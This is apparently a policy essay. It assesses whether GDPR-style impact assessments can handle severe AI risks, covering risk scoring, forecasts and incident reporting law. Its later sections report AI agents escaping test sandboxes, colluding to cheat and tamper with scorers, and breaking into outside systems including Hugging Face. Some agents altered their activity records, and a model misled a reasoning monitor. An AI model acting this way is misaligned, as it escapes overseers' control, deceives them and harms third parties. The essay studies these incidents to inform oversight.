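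The law therefore covers severe harm only if it is sufficiently linked to the processing of personal data. Kloza and colleagues classify damage to public health, the economy, the environment and democracy as outside the GDPR's scope. They add that data protection law doesn't protect social groups, or people who can't be identified from the data.

If a chatbot leaks patients' messages and a patient loses their job as a result, the harm is clearly within the scope of a DPIA. If a model helps someone make a virus that kills people, the harm is physical, but it comes from the information the model provides about viruses, not from anyone's personal data. A lawyer could argue that the provider trained the model on personal data, so everything the model does is a consequence of that processing. But this link is weak. A provider that managed to remove all personal data from its training material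 could avoid the duty to assess the training, and its model would be just as dangerous.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) sorts the large-scale risks described in 86 academic papers into 13 categories, without judging how plausible those risks are. A DPIA suits two of the categories well, discrimination and fundamental rights, and could cover parts of others, such as democracy. It would mostly miss loss of control, warfare, security, economic disruption and the concentration of power.

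This is easier to fix than the scoring, because lawmakers can do it with better wording. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk already includes harm to public health, public security and society as a whole.

### Two risks on one grid

Suppose a provider identifies two risks from a new model's first year of use. Risk A is a 50% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and risk B is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, which is the average toll if the year were repeated many times. The result is 500 for A and 1,000 for B, so by this measure B is twice as bad.

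On CNIL's four-level scales, both risks get a 4 for severity, because the top level already includes a single death. A gets a 4 for likelihood and B gets a 1. Multiplying severity by likelihood, as the hospital's DPIA does, gives A a score of 16 and B a score of 4. The hospital's thresholds would make A a high risk and B a low one. B would have the same score as the hospital's remaining risk of an outsider reading some conversations with the names removed.

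| Risk | Chance in the year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| B, if ten times likelier | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| B, if ten times less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The last two rows show what happens if the provider's estimate for B is wrong by a factor of ten. B might be a fifth as bad as A or 20 times as bad, and its score would still be 4.

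Tenfold errors are easy to make. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that multiplies the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Estimates of 25%, 2% and 2% give a risk of 1 in 10,000. If each estimate is too low by a factor of just over two, the true risk is about 1 in 1,000.

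Uncertainty about B's probability also raises its expected harm. If the provider considers all three probabilities in the table equally plausible, B's expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 3,700, because the high estimate raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. A provider that is unsure about a small probability should therefore worry more than if it were certain.

Expected deaths are not the only sensible measure. Some people would put B even further ahead of A, because a society may never recover from losing 10 million people. Others would deal with A first because it will probably happen. The four-by-four grid puts A first without anyone having argued for that ranking.

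The EDPB advises that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even when it is unlikely, which would stop a careful provider from dismissing B. But the same advice applies to the hospital's chatbot, which could also kill someone. A provider with a dozen risks in the top category would still not know which to work on first.

### Why risk matrices put risks in the wrong order

Grids of this kind, called risk matrices, are common far beyond data protection. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.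 Severe AI risks probably fit this pattern, since the largest disasters are presumably among the least likely.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example by Cox and others about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ten-pound spill would be rated more severe and so riskier overall. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

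The DPIA's severity and likelihood scales only rank risks, so multiplying a severity of 4 by a likelihood of 3 produces a number with no clear meaning.

A better scale would go up one step for each factor of ten. A thousand deaths would score 3 and ten million would score 7, while a probability of 1 in 10,000 would score −4. The assessor would add the two scores, because adding exponents of ten multiplies the numbers they represent. A would then score about 2.7 and B would score 3, which correctly ranks B higher in expected deaths. Murray and colleagues describe a ten-level matrix for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that uses wide bands of this sort and runs up to global catastrophe. An assessor using such a scale would still have to estimate the probability.

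### Harm without precedent or repair

The hospital could estimate how often its chatbot would go wrong by testing it on 1,000 old cases. Nobody has a comparable set of past AI catastrophes, and a period without one is only weak evidence that the probability is very low. To rule out a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone, at 95% confidence, we would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

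*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, compares AI risk modeling with flood insurance, where analysts can check their models against records of past floods. AI risk analysts have no such check for catastrophes, and would get the evidence only if the disasters they hope to prevent happened.

Fines also do little to deter companies from taking such a risk. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be fined $600 million, the most the AI Act allows for a provider of that size, if risk B came about. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected fine is $60,000, or about a minute and a half of the company's revenue. A regulator can deter carelessness better by fining a company for a poor assessment before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone reads the assessment in time.

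The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for damage caused by an infringement, but no company could compensate the families of 10 million people, and many of those families might have no claim. Kloza and colleagues argue that organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify risks, and are not liable merely because they missed one. That is fair to a careful company, but it also means that a company can follow the law, miss a catastrophic risk, and leave others to bear the loss.

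Those strangers have no say beforehand either. The hospital can survey its patients about the chatbot because it knows who they are, but almost anyone could die in an epidemic. It isn't enough for a provider to ask its customers, because they get the benefits of the model and can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe the decision that a risk is acceptable as partly technical and partly moral. They argue that under the AI Act, a company's safety team and managers should not make the moral part alone, and that somebody should investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable. In most frameworks now in force, the company still decides for itself.

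### Small risks that add up

Under the GDPR, each organisation assesses its own use of a technology. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on the same model, and each product has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. Every company could honestly rate the likelihood as negligible. If the products fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%, in one year and about 18% over two years.

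No deployer would find this risk in its own DPIA. A regulator that collected all 10,000 DPIAs would not find it in the scores either, because there is no rule for how many "low" ratings add up to a "high" one.

Products built on the same model may also fail together. A faulty update could make the chatbot at every hospital using that model misjudge the same symptoms on the same night. Each hospital might have listed the emergency department across town as its backup, without knowing that the department used the same model. If the risk for each product stays the same, shared failures make disasters less frequent but much larger.

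Uuk and colleagues found that the literature describes systemic risks as mostly cumulative, rarely the result of a single cause, and often without anyone clearly responsible. This is a strong reason to have the provider add up the risks. A deployer doesn't know who else uses the model, but a provider that runs the model on its own servers can count its customers and watch for failures they have in common. Only a regulator could add up the risks from several providers. Once people can download a model's weights, nobody knows how many users it has.

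### Limits on probability and capability

Aviation regulators use a fixed limit instead of a grid. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule under which a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

A risk acceptance criterion for AI could take the same form. Suppose a law allowed at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than a million people. Risk B would exceed this limit a hundredfold. Even if the provider had overestimated B's probability tenfold, B would still be ten times over the limit, so a poor estimate would be good enough to decide. The method is much less useful close to the limit. If the provider put the risk at 1 in 2,000,000 and could be wrong by a factor of ten, nobody could tell whether the model met the limit.

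The one-in-a-million limit is invented, and somebody would have to choose the real one. Gipiškis and colleagues note that engineers in mature industries can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but developers of general-purpose AI have no such standard to consult.

Limits that companies don't set themselves have some support among experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about red lines, set by a third party, that would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. The survey generously assumed that competent regulators would oversee the measures, and only about 8% of respondents came from industry.

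Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimating probabilities. A provider might promise stronger safeguards once its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, however likely it is that anyone will try. This has an advantage for risks like B, because a provider can test what a model does far more easily than it can predict what criminals will do.

But a capability is only a source of risk, as Jackson and colleagues stress. A model with expert knowledge of viruses is much less dangerous if 100 vetted laboratories can use it than if 100 million anonymous users can. A threshold also doesn't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, so the provider can't tell whether it has done enough.

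### Step-by-step models of cyberattacks

Researchers link a capability to a harm by writing out a scenario and estimating each part of it. Murray and colleagues propose calculating the expected damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose that AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to eight, the success rate to 3% and the damage per successful attack to $1.2 million. Each number rises by no more than 60%, but the expected damage rises to about $86 million a year. A provider that looked at only one of the four numbers would miss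 most of the increase.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of attack. They first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI, and then how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain test problems. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help with the second step, and nine agreed. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, these nine experts gave their best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers.

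This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. A computer then drew random values from the ranges many times to find the spread of possible damage.

The AI available in autumn 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But the individual estimates were shaky. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts' answers on quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', although the two groups gave similar probabilities. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet.

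### Forecasts of an epidemic

Cybercriminals attack often enough to give researchers a starting point for estimating risk. For an epidemic caused with the help of AI, researchers depend much more on asking people to estimate probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how specific AI capabilities would change that risk.

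*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based partly on past cases, to estimate the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Source | Yearly risk to start with | Supposed change in AI | Yearly risk afterwards |
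|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.15% | AI helps many more science graduates make such a virus and plan an attack | 1.0% |
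| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | In a trial, 25% of beginners succeed at laboratory tasks with AI, and 5% without | 0.7% |

The increase from 0.15% to 1.0% would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. All of these risks are far above B's 1 in 10,000. A grid with four levels of likelihood might still put all of them in the lowest level.

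The similarity of the figures offers limited reassurance, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys and the medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is much larger than a tenfold error in B.

Some of the forecasts can already be checked against evidence. Most participants in the first survey thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

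Respondents to the later survey also predicted the results of a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median prediction was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%.

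So experts had expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, and had overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work. Both errors were large, and they went in opposite directions, so a regulator can't correct for them by always adjusting expert estimates upwards or downwards. When participants in the later survey learned the results of the trial, their median estimate for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. However, the trial tested older models, so its results are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

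### The charge of false precision

Critics of numerical estimates object that a figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement when it is closer to an opinion. Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who build these models. Malcolm Murray, who was lead author on the cyberattack estimates, also co-wrote the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. Experts at the workshop doubted that the available data justify complicated models. Jackson and colleagues warn that more detail can create a false sense of accuracy, because the result may swing widely with assumptions nobody can check.

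In a risk model with ten uncertain quantities, there are 45 pairs, and the quantities in any pair might rise and fall together. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, because estimating how each pair is related would require even more guesswork.

Experts' estimates can also miss rare extremes. Suppose 99 out of 100 possible epidemics would kill 10,000 people each, and one would kill 100 million. That one accounts for 99% of the expected deaths, but an expert who thinks of a typical epidemic will leave it out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling the extremes separately. They also don't claim that it works for harms that build up gradually, such as disruption of the labour market.

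Using language models as experts is cheaper, but a provider could end up relying on an AI's opinion of how dangerous AI is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the limits of elicitation for frontier AI as underexplored, even when the experts are human.

Going back to verbal ratings would not remove this uncertainty. A provider that calls a risk "low" has made the same guesses without showing them, and nobody can prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime and the damage stays flat, reviewers know they need to re-examine the model. Nobody can check an estimate of B that directly, but researchers can check parts of it, as they did in the laboratory trial.

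Analysts can also show how unsure they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis. The simplest identifies only the worst case, and the most advanced produces a set of curves showing the probability of each amount of harm and the analyst's confidence in that probability. For B, "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" would reflect the analyst's uncertainty better than "1 in 10,000", and would be more useful than "4".

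Rough numbers can be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that the same measure may prevent most of the damage in two models, even if their estimates of the total damage differ widely. They recommend using several models and examining where the results differ to learn which assumptions matter.

Rough numbers are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because they cover only the scenarios someone thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and another estimate their likelihood and damage, as an insurer would. Separating the groups should make it harder for the author of a vivid story to exaggerate its odds, but neither group can estimate the probability of a disaster nobody has imagined.

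Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, as the workshop's experts suggested. Suppose a provider estimates the combined probability of ten separate ways its model could cause a mass-casualty event. If the estimates are sound and the total is well above the legal limit, the provider should hold the model back, because the scenarios it left out can only add to the total. If the total is below the limit, the provider has shown only that those ten scenarios are tolerable.

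## What if the danger appears after the assessment, or before release?

A provider can leave a danger out of its assessment because nobody has imagined it, or because it arises at a time the assessment doesn't cover. A DPIA covers a planned activity, which suits a canteen camera whose use will change little over a year. A frontier model can cause harm after release, through a use or behaviour that no assessor listed. It can also cause harm before release, while the provider is training it, testing it or using it internally. More frequent reviews of released models would not prevent a disaster during a test.

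### A product without a fixed plan

The fictional hospital can describe what its triage chatbot will do because it chose what to build, but the provider of the underlying language model finds out what the model can do by testing it after training. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, called the capabilities of general-purpose AI "difficult to estimate reliably" and found no consensus on how to predict progress. Experts' later mistakes about AI and virology suggest that prediction is still hard.

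Customers then add to what the model can do by connecting it to email, databases or payment systems, writing their own instructions for it, and deciding how long it may work unsupervised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one set of hacking tests, a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A business that writes its own instructions may lose some of that protection.

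OpenAI's agents were also more likely to probe the limits of their test environment the longer they were allowed to work on these tests, according to the company's technical report. A product that lets an agent run for a day instead of an hour could therefore be more dangerous, even if the model and its purpose stayed the same.

### Harm after release

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The attackers had used Anthropic's own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

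Most of these harms were not strictly emergent. Anyone assessing a frontier model in 2025 would have listed cyberattacks, for example. But before release, a provider can't know who will attempt one, how they will do it and how much the model will help them. Monitoring can reveal this, and Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. But the cases include only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, and a provider can't monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

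A harm that nobody listed is harder to catch, because the provider doesn't know what to look for. In one of Anthropic's business tests, Claude Fable 5 produced justifications for joining in price-fixing, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. Suppose 5,000 shops in a city let the same model set their prices, and those prices slowly rise together. No single conversation would look like an attack, so a filter for malicious users would find nothing, and the pattern might go unnoticed until economists spotted it a year later.

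### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A law requiring an assessment before release would never have applied to it.

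OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because those safeguards would have hidden the models' full abilities. It contained the agents in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

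The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they wrote down most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

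OpenAI had tested the sandbox before relying on it. The company also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. Staff had seen several warnings by the time of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
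| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the internal system that hosted the messages offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has stopped the attack itself, announces it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents, and announces this the next day |

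California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

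The dates support the state's view of the general danger. Agents had been getting around their restrictions for more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The particular route was much harder to foresee, since it depended on previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind. But an assessor could have justified keeping the tests off until the isolation was stronger without predicting the route, because the agents had got out before and how they were working together was not fully understood. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

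The account of those missed signals comes mainly from OpenAI. The outside investigators looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation from their review.

### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same contractor had built. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

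Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.

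Anthropic had audited its models before release, but the audits "did not warn us" of problems this severe. Earlier reports on its models had described the same recklessness in pursuing a task and the same tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, but in milder forms. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. In DPIA terms, it had identified the risk but scored it too low.

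These incidents show that the assessment itself can cause harm, which is rarely true of a DPIA. A school can assess a canteen camera without filming anyone, but a provider that wants to know whether its model can break into computers has to let it try. Independent testers face the same danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

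Assessing a test before running it is better than running fewer tests, which would only delay the discovery of a dangerous ability until after release. The assessment would cover what the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would notice and who could stop it.

### What a test result can show

Even a safely run test can mislead, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or break rules because it treats the consequences as imaginary.

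Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way, so Anthropic can't tell how far the figures apply to real systems. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and more safeguards are running. But it also says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

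Even if a model behaved well in all 150 runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, up to about 24 of 1,200 agents would behave harmfully. When agents can communicate, a low rate of bad behaviour per agent is a poor measure of the danger from the whole group, because one agent's methods can spread to others. At OpenAI, a single agent worked out a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

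### Checks during training

Assessments at set points in training could catch some dangers before anyone uses the finished model. OpenAI reviewed a past training run that contributed to its research model and found that serious forms of forbidden communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. A check halfway through might have revealed the trend, though OpenAI found it only after learning from the attack what to look for.

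Checking for training tasks that reward cheating could also help, and a provider could do this before it has a model to test. None of the commercial models Anthropic tried attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but an experimental model it had trained in ways that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs.

OpenAI now plans to evaluate models throughout their development, including those it will never release. It is also setting thresholds for when to contain a model immediately, correct it during training or wait until the next run. The plans are sensible, although the company chooses the thresholds. They also require money and time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

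A dangerous ability can appear between scheduled checks. If a provider tests a model every 30 days and the ability appears on day 31, staff could work with the model for another 29 days before the next test. The provider should therefore also run a check before it gives the model new tools, internet access or more independence.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a risk report only when it deploys a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding cases where the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore never has to publish a report on it.

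The quarterly summaries that large developers send the state cover internal use, but they would have been little help here. If OpenAI sent them at the end of each calendar quarter, one would have arrived less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and the next about eleven weeks after it.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the preceding weeks, when the agents were mostly interfering with OpenAI's own systems, even though a warning is most useful before there is an outside victim.

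Fortune (2026) reports one expert's concern that the change could also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That is a good reason to exempt small companies from the duty, as SB 53 already does with its revenue threshold, but there is little reason to exempt the largest companies' internal models, which are often the most capable in existence.

### Reporting what went wrong

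The GDPR has a separate duty for accidents. Under Article 33, a controller must report a breach of personal data to its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller can send details later if it doesn't have them. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and sets a much higher threshold for reporting. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, partly because it happened during a safety evaluation. The attack could arguably fall under the law's last category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to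 get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and some agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. But the deception must also clearly increase the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to prove here.

The GDPR requires the organisation that controls the stolen data to report a breach. That would have been Hugging Face, but OpenAI had the evidence of why its agents attacked. An AI incident law therefore has to put the reporting duty on the AI provider.

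A reporting deadline doesn't help while the provider is unaware of the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' role four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, missed the incident, and it later searched 481 million records. Providers with a duty to report incidents should therefore also have a duty to search for them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

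Reports of near misses would have given a regulator the signs from May and June. But officials might also receive thousands of trivial reports, much as data protection authorities did under the general notification duty that the EU abandoned. A narrower rule could cover only cases where a model gets past a restriction its developer had set and relied on.

First reports can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it took them for part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. A regulator that had read only the July account might have asked only for better network settings. This is why the GDPR's arrangement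 of a quick notice followed by fuller details suits AI incidents.

The public may learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen writes that OpenAI filed a report about a different episode, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported on time.

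### Monitoring and the power to stop

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and a different attack might be harder to spot.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also an AI model, treated this as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions. Other monitors that Anthropic has built since would have caught the behaviour.

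Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI's security software raised one on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a DPIA, by contrast, processing continues during a review unless the controller or a regulator decides to halt it.

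### Reassessment without end

The GDPR doesn't specify how large a change in risk must be before a controller has to review its DPIA. SB 53 lets each large developer describe how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new public report.

Frequent small updates can add up to a large change without triggering such a rule. Suppose a provider reassesses a model only when an update makes it at least 20% better at a dangerous task than the previous version. Ten updates of 5% each would never trigger a reassessment, although together they would make the model 63% better. If the provider instead compared each version with the last one it had fully assessed, the fourth update would trigger a reassessment. Other triggers could include new tools, longer unsupervised work, wider access and any escape from a test environment.

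A company that constantly updates its assessment can always say that the current version isn't final. Snap did this when it told the ICO that its DPIA was a "live document". A frontier provider has even more opportunities to do so. It could call a model a research prototype in May, say in July that it is still investigating an incident, and answer in September that a newer model has replaced the old one. Each statement might be true, but the provider would never have to say whether the original model was safe enough to run.

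A provider can keep its assessment up to date and still leave a fixed record of each decision if it saves a dated version each time, with its evidence and reasons for going ahead. Before restarting the hacking tests on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to write down why it thought the sandbox would hold after agents had already escaped it. It could have revised that judgement the next day, but investigators could still read the original decision and the reasons for it.

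## What would have to change for the template to fit severe AI risks?

Even if OpenAI had written down its reasons for restarting the hacking tests, it would still have assessed its own risk and safeguards and decided for itself whether to go ahead.

For severe AI risks, a law would have to give outsiders a part in those judgements. Six changes to the template would do this, and EU law already contains parts of several of them. Hardly anyone has proposed them as changes to the DPIA, so any assessment of how well they would work together rests mostly on inference.

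### A trigger the company does not control

A controller that rates its residual risk as medium never has to consult a regulator. A frontier AI law could instead base the duty to notify on facts that outsiders can check, such as the size of a training run, a score on a standard test, a model's first connection to the internet or its escape from a test environment. The provider would then have to notify the regulator even if it considered its safeguards adequate.

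The EU has argued over a milder version of this idea. The AI Act lets some providers decide that their own system is not high-risk, and the European Commission proposed to stop making them register such systems in a public database. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter, welcomed the Parliament and Council's decision to keep registration, but objected that the database would leave out the provider's reason for exempting itself, which outsiders need in order to judge whether the provider was right.

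With an outside trigger, reviewers will spend time examining many harmless models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists the weakness of computing thresholds as a filter among its five main difficulties. A second filter would reduce the number of full reviews. Suppose 40 models a year cross the threshold and five are dangerous. A week of standard tests flags ten models, including four of the dangerous ones. The regulator then has ten full reviews to do instead of 40, but one dangerous model gets through. The regulator could catch more dangerous models by flagging more models, but it would then have more reviews to do.

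### A wait until the review ends

The second change is a standstill that would bar the provider from releasing the model, or widening its use inside the company, until the review was over.

The law would have to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe medicine, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Treating a missed deadline as permission lets dangerous products through when the agency is overworked, while treating it as refusal lets the agency block a product by doing nothing. Refusal is the safer default for a model whose weights nobody could take back, as long as the provider can ask a court to order a decision.

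Delaying a model's release for review is expensive. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a ten-week review postpones $1 billion of revenue, and customers go without the model's benefits in the meantime. The hardest case is a model that finds security flaws. While hospitals wait for permission to use it to repair their systems, criminals may be using another developer's model to break in. The regulator could let vetted defenders use the model during the review, but it would have to vet them quickly.

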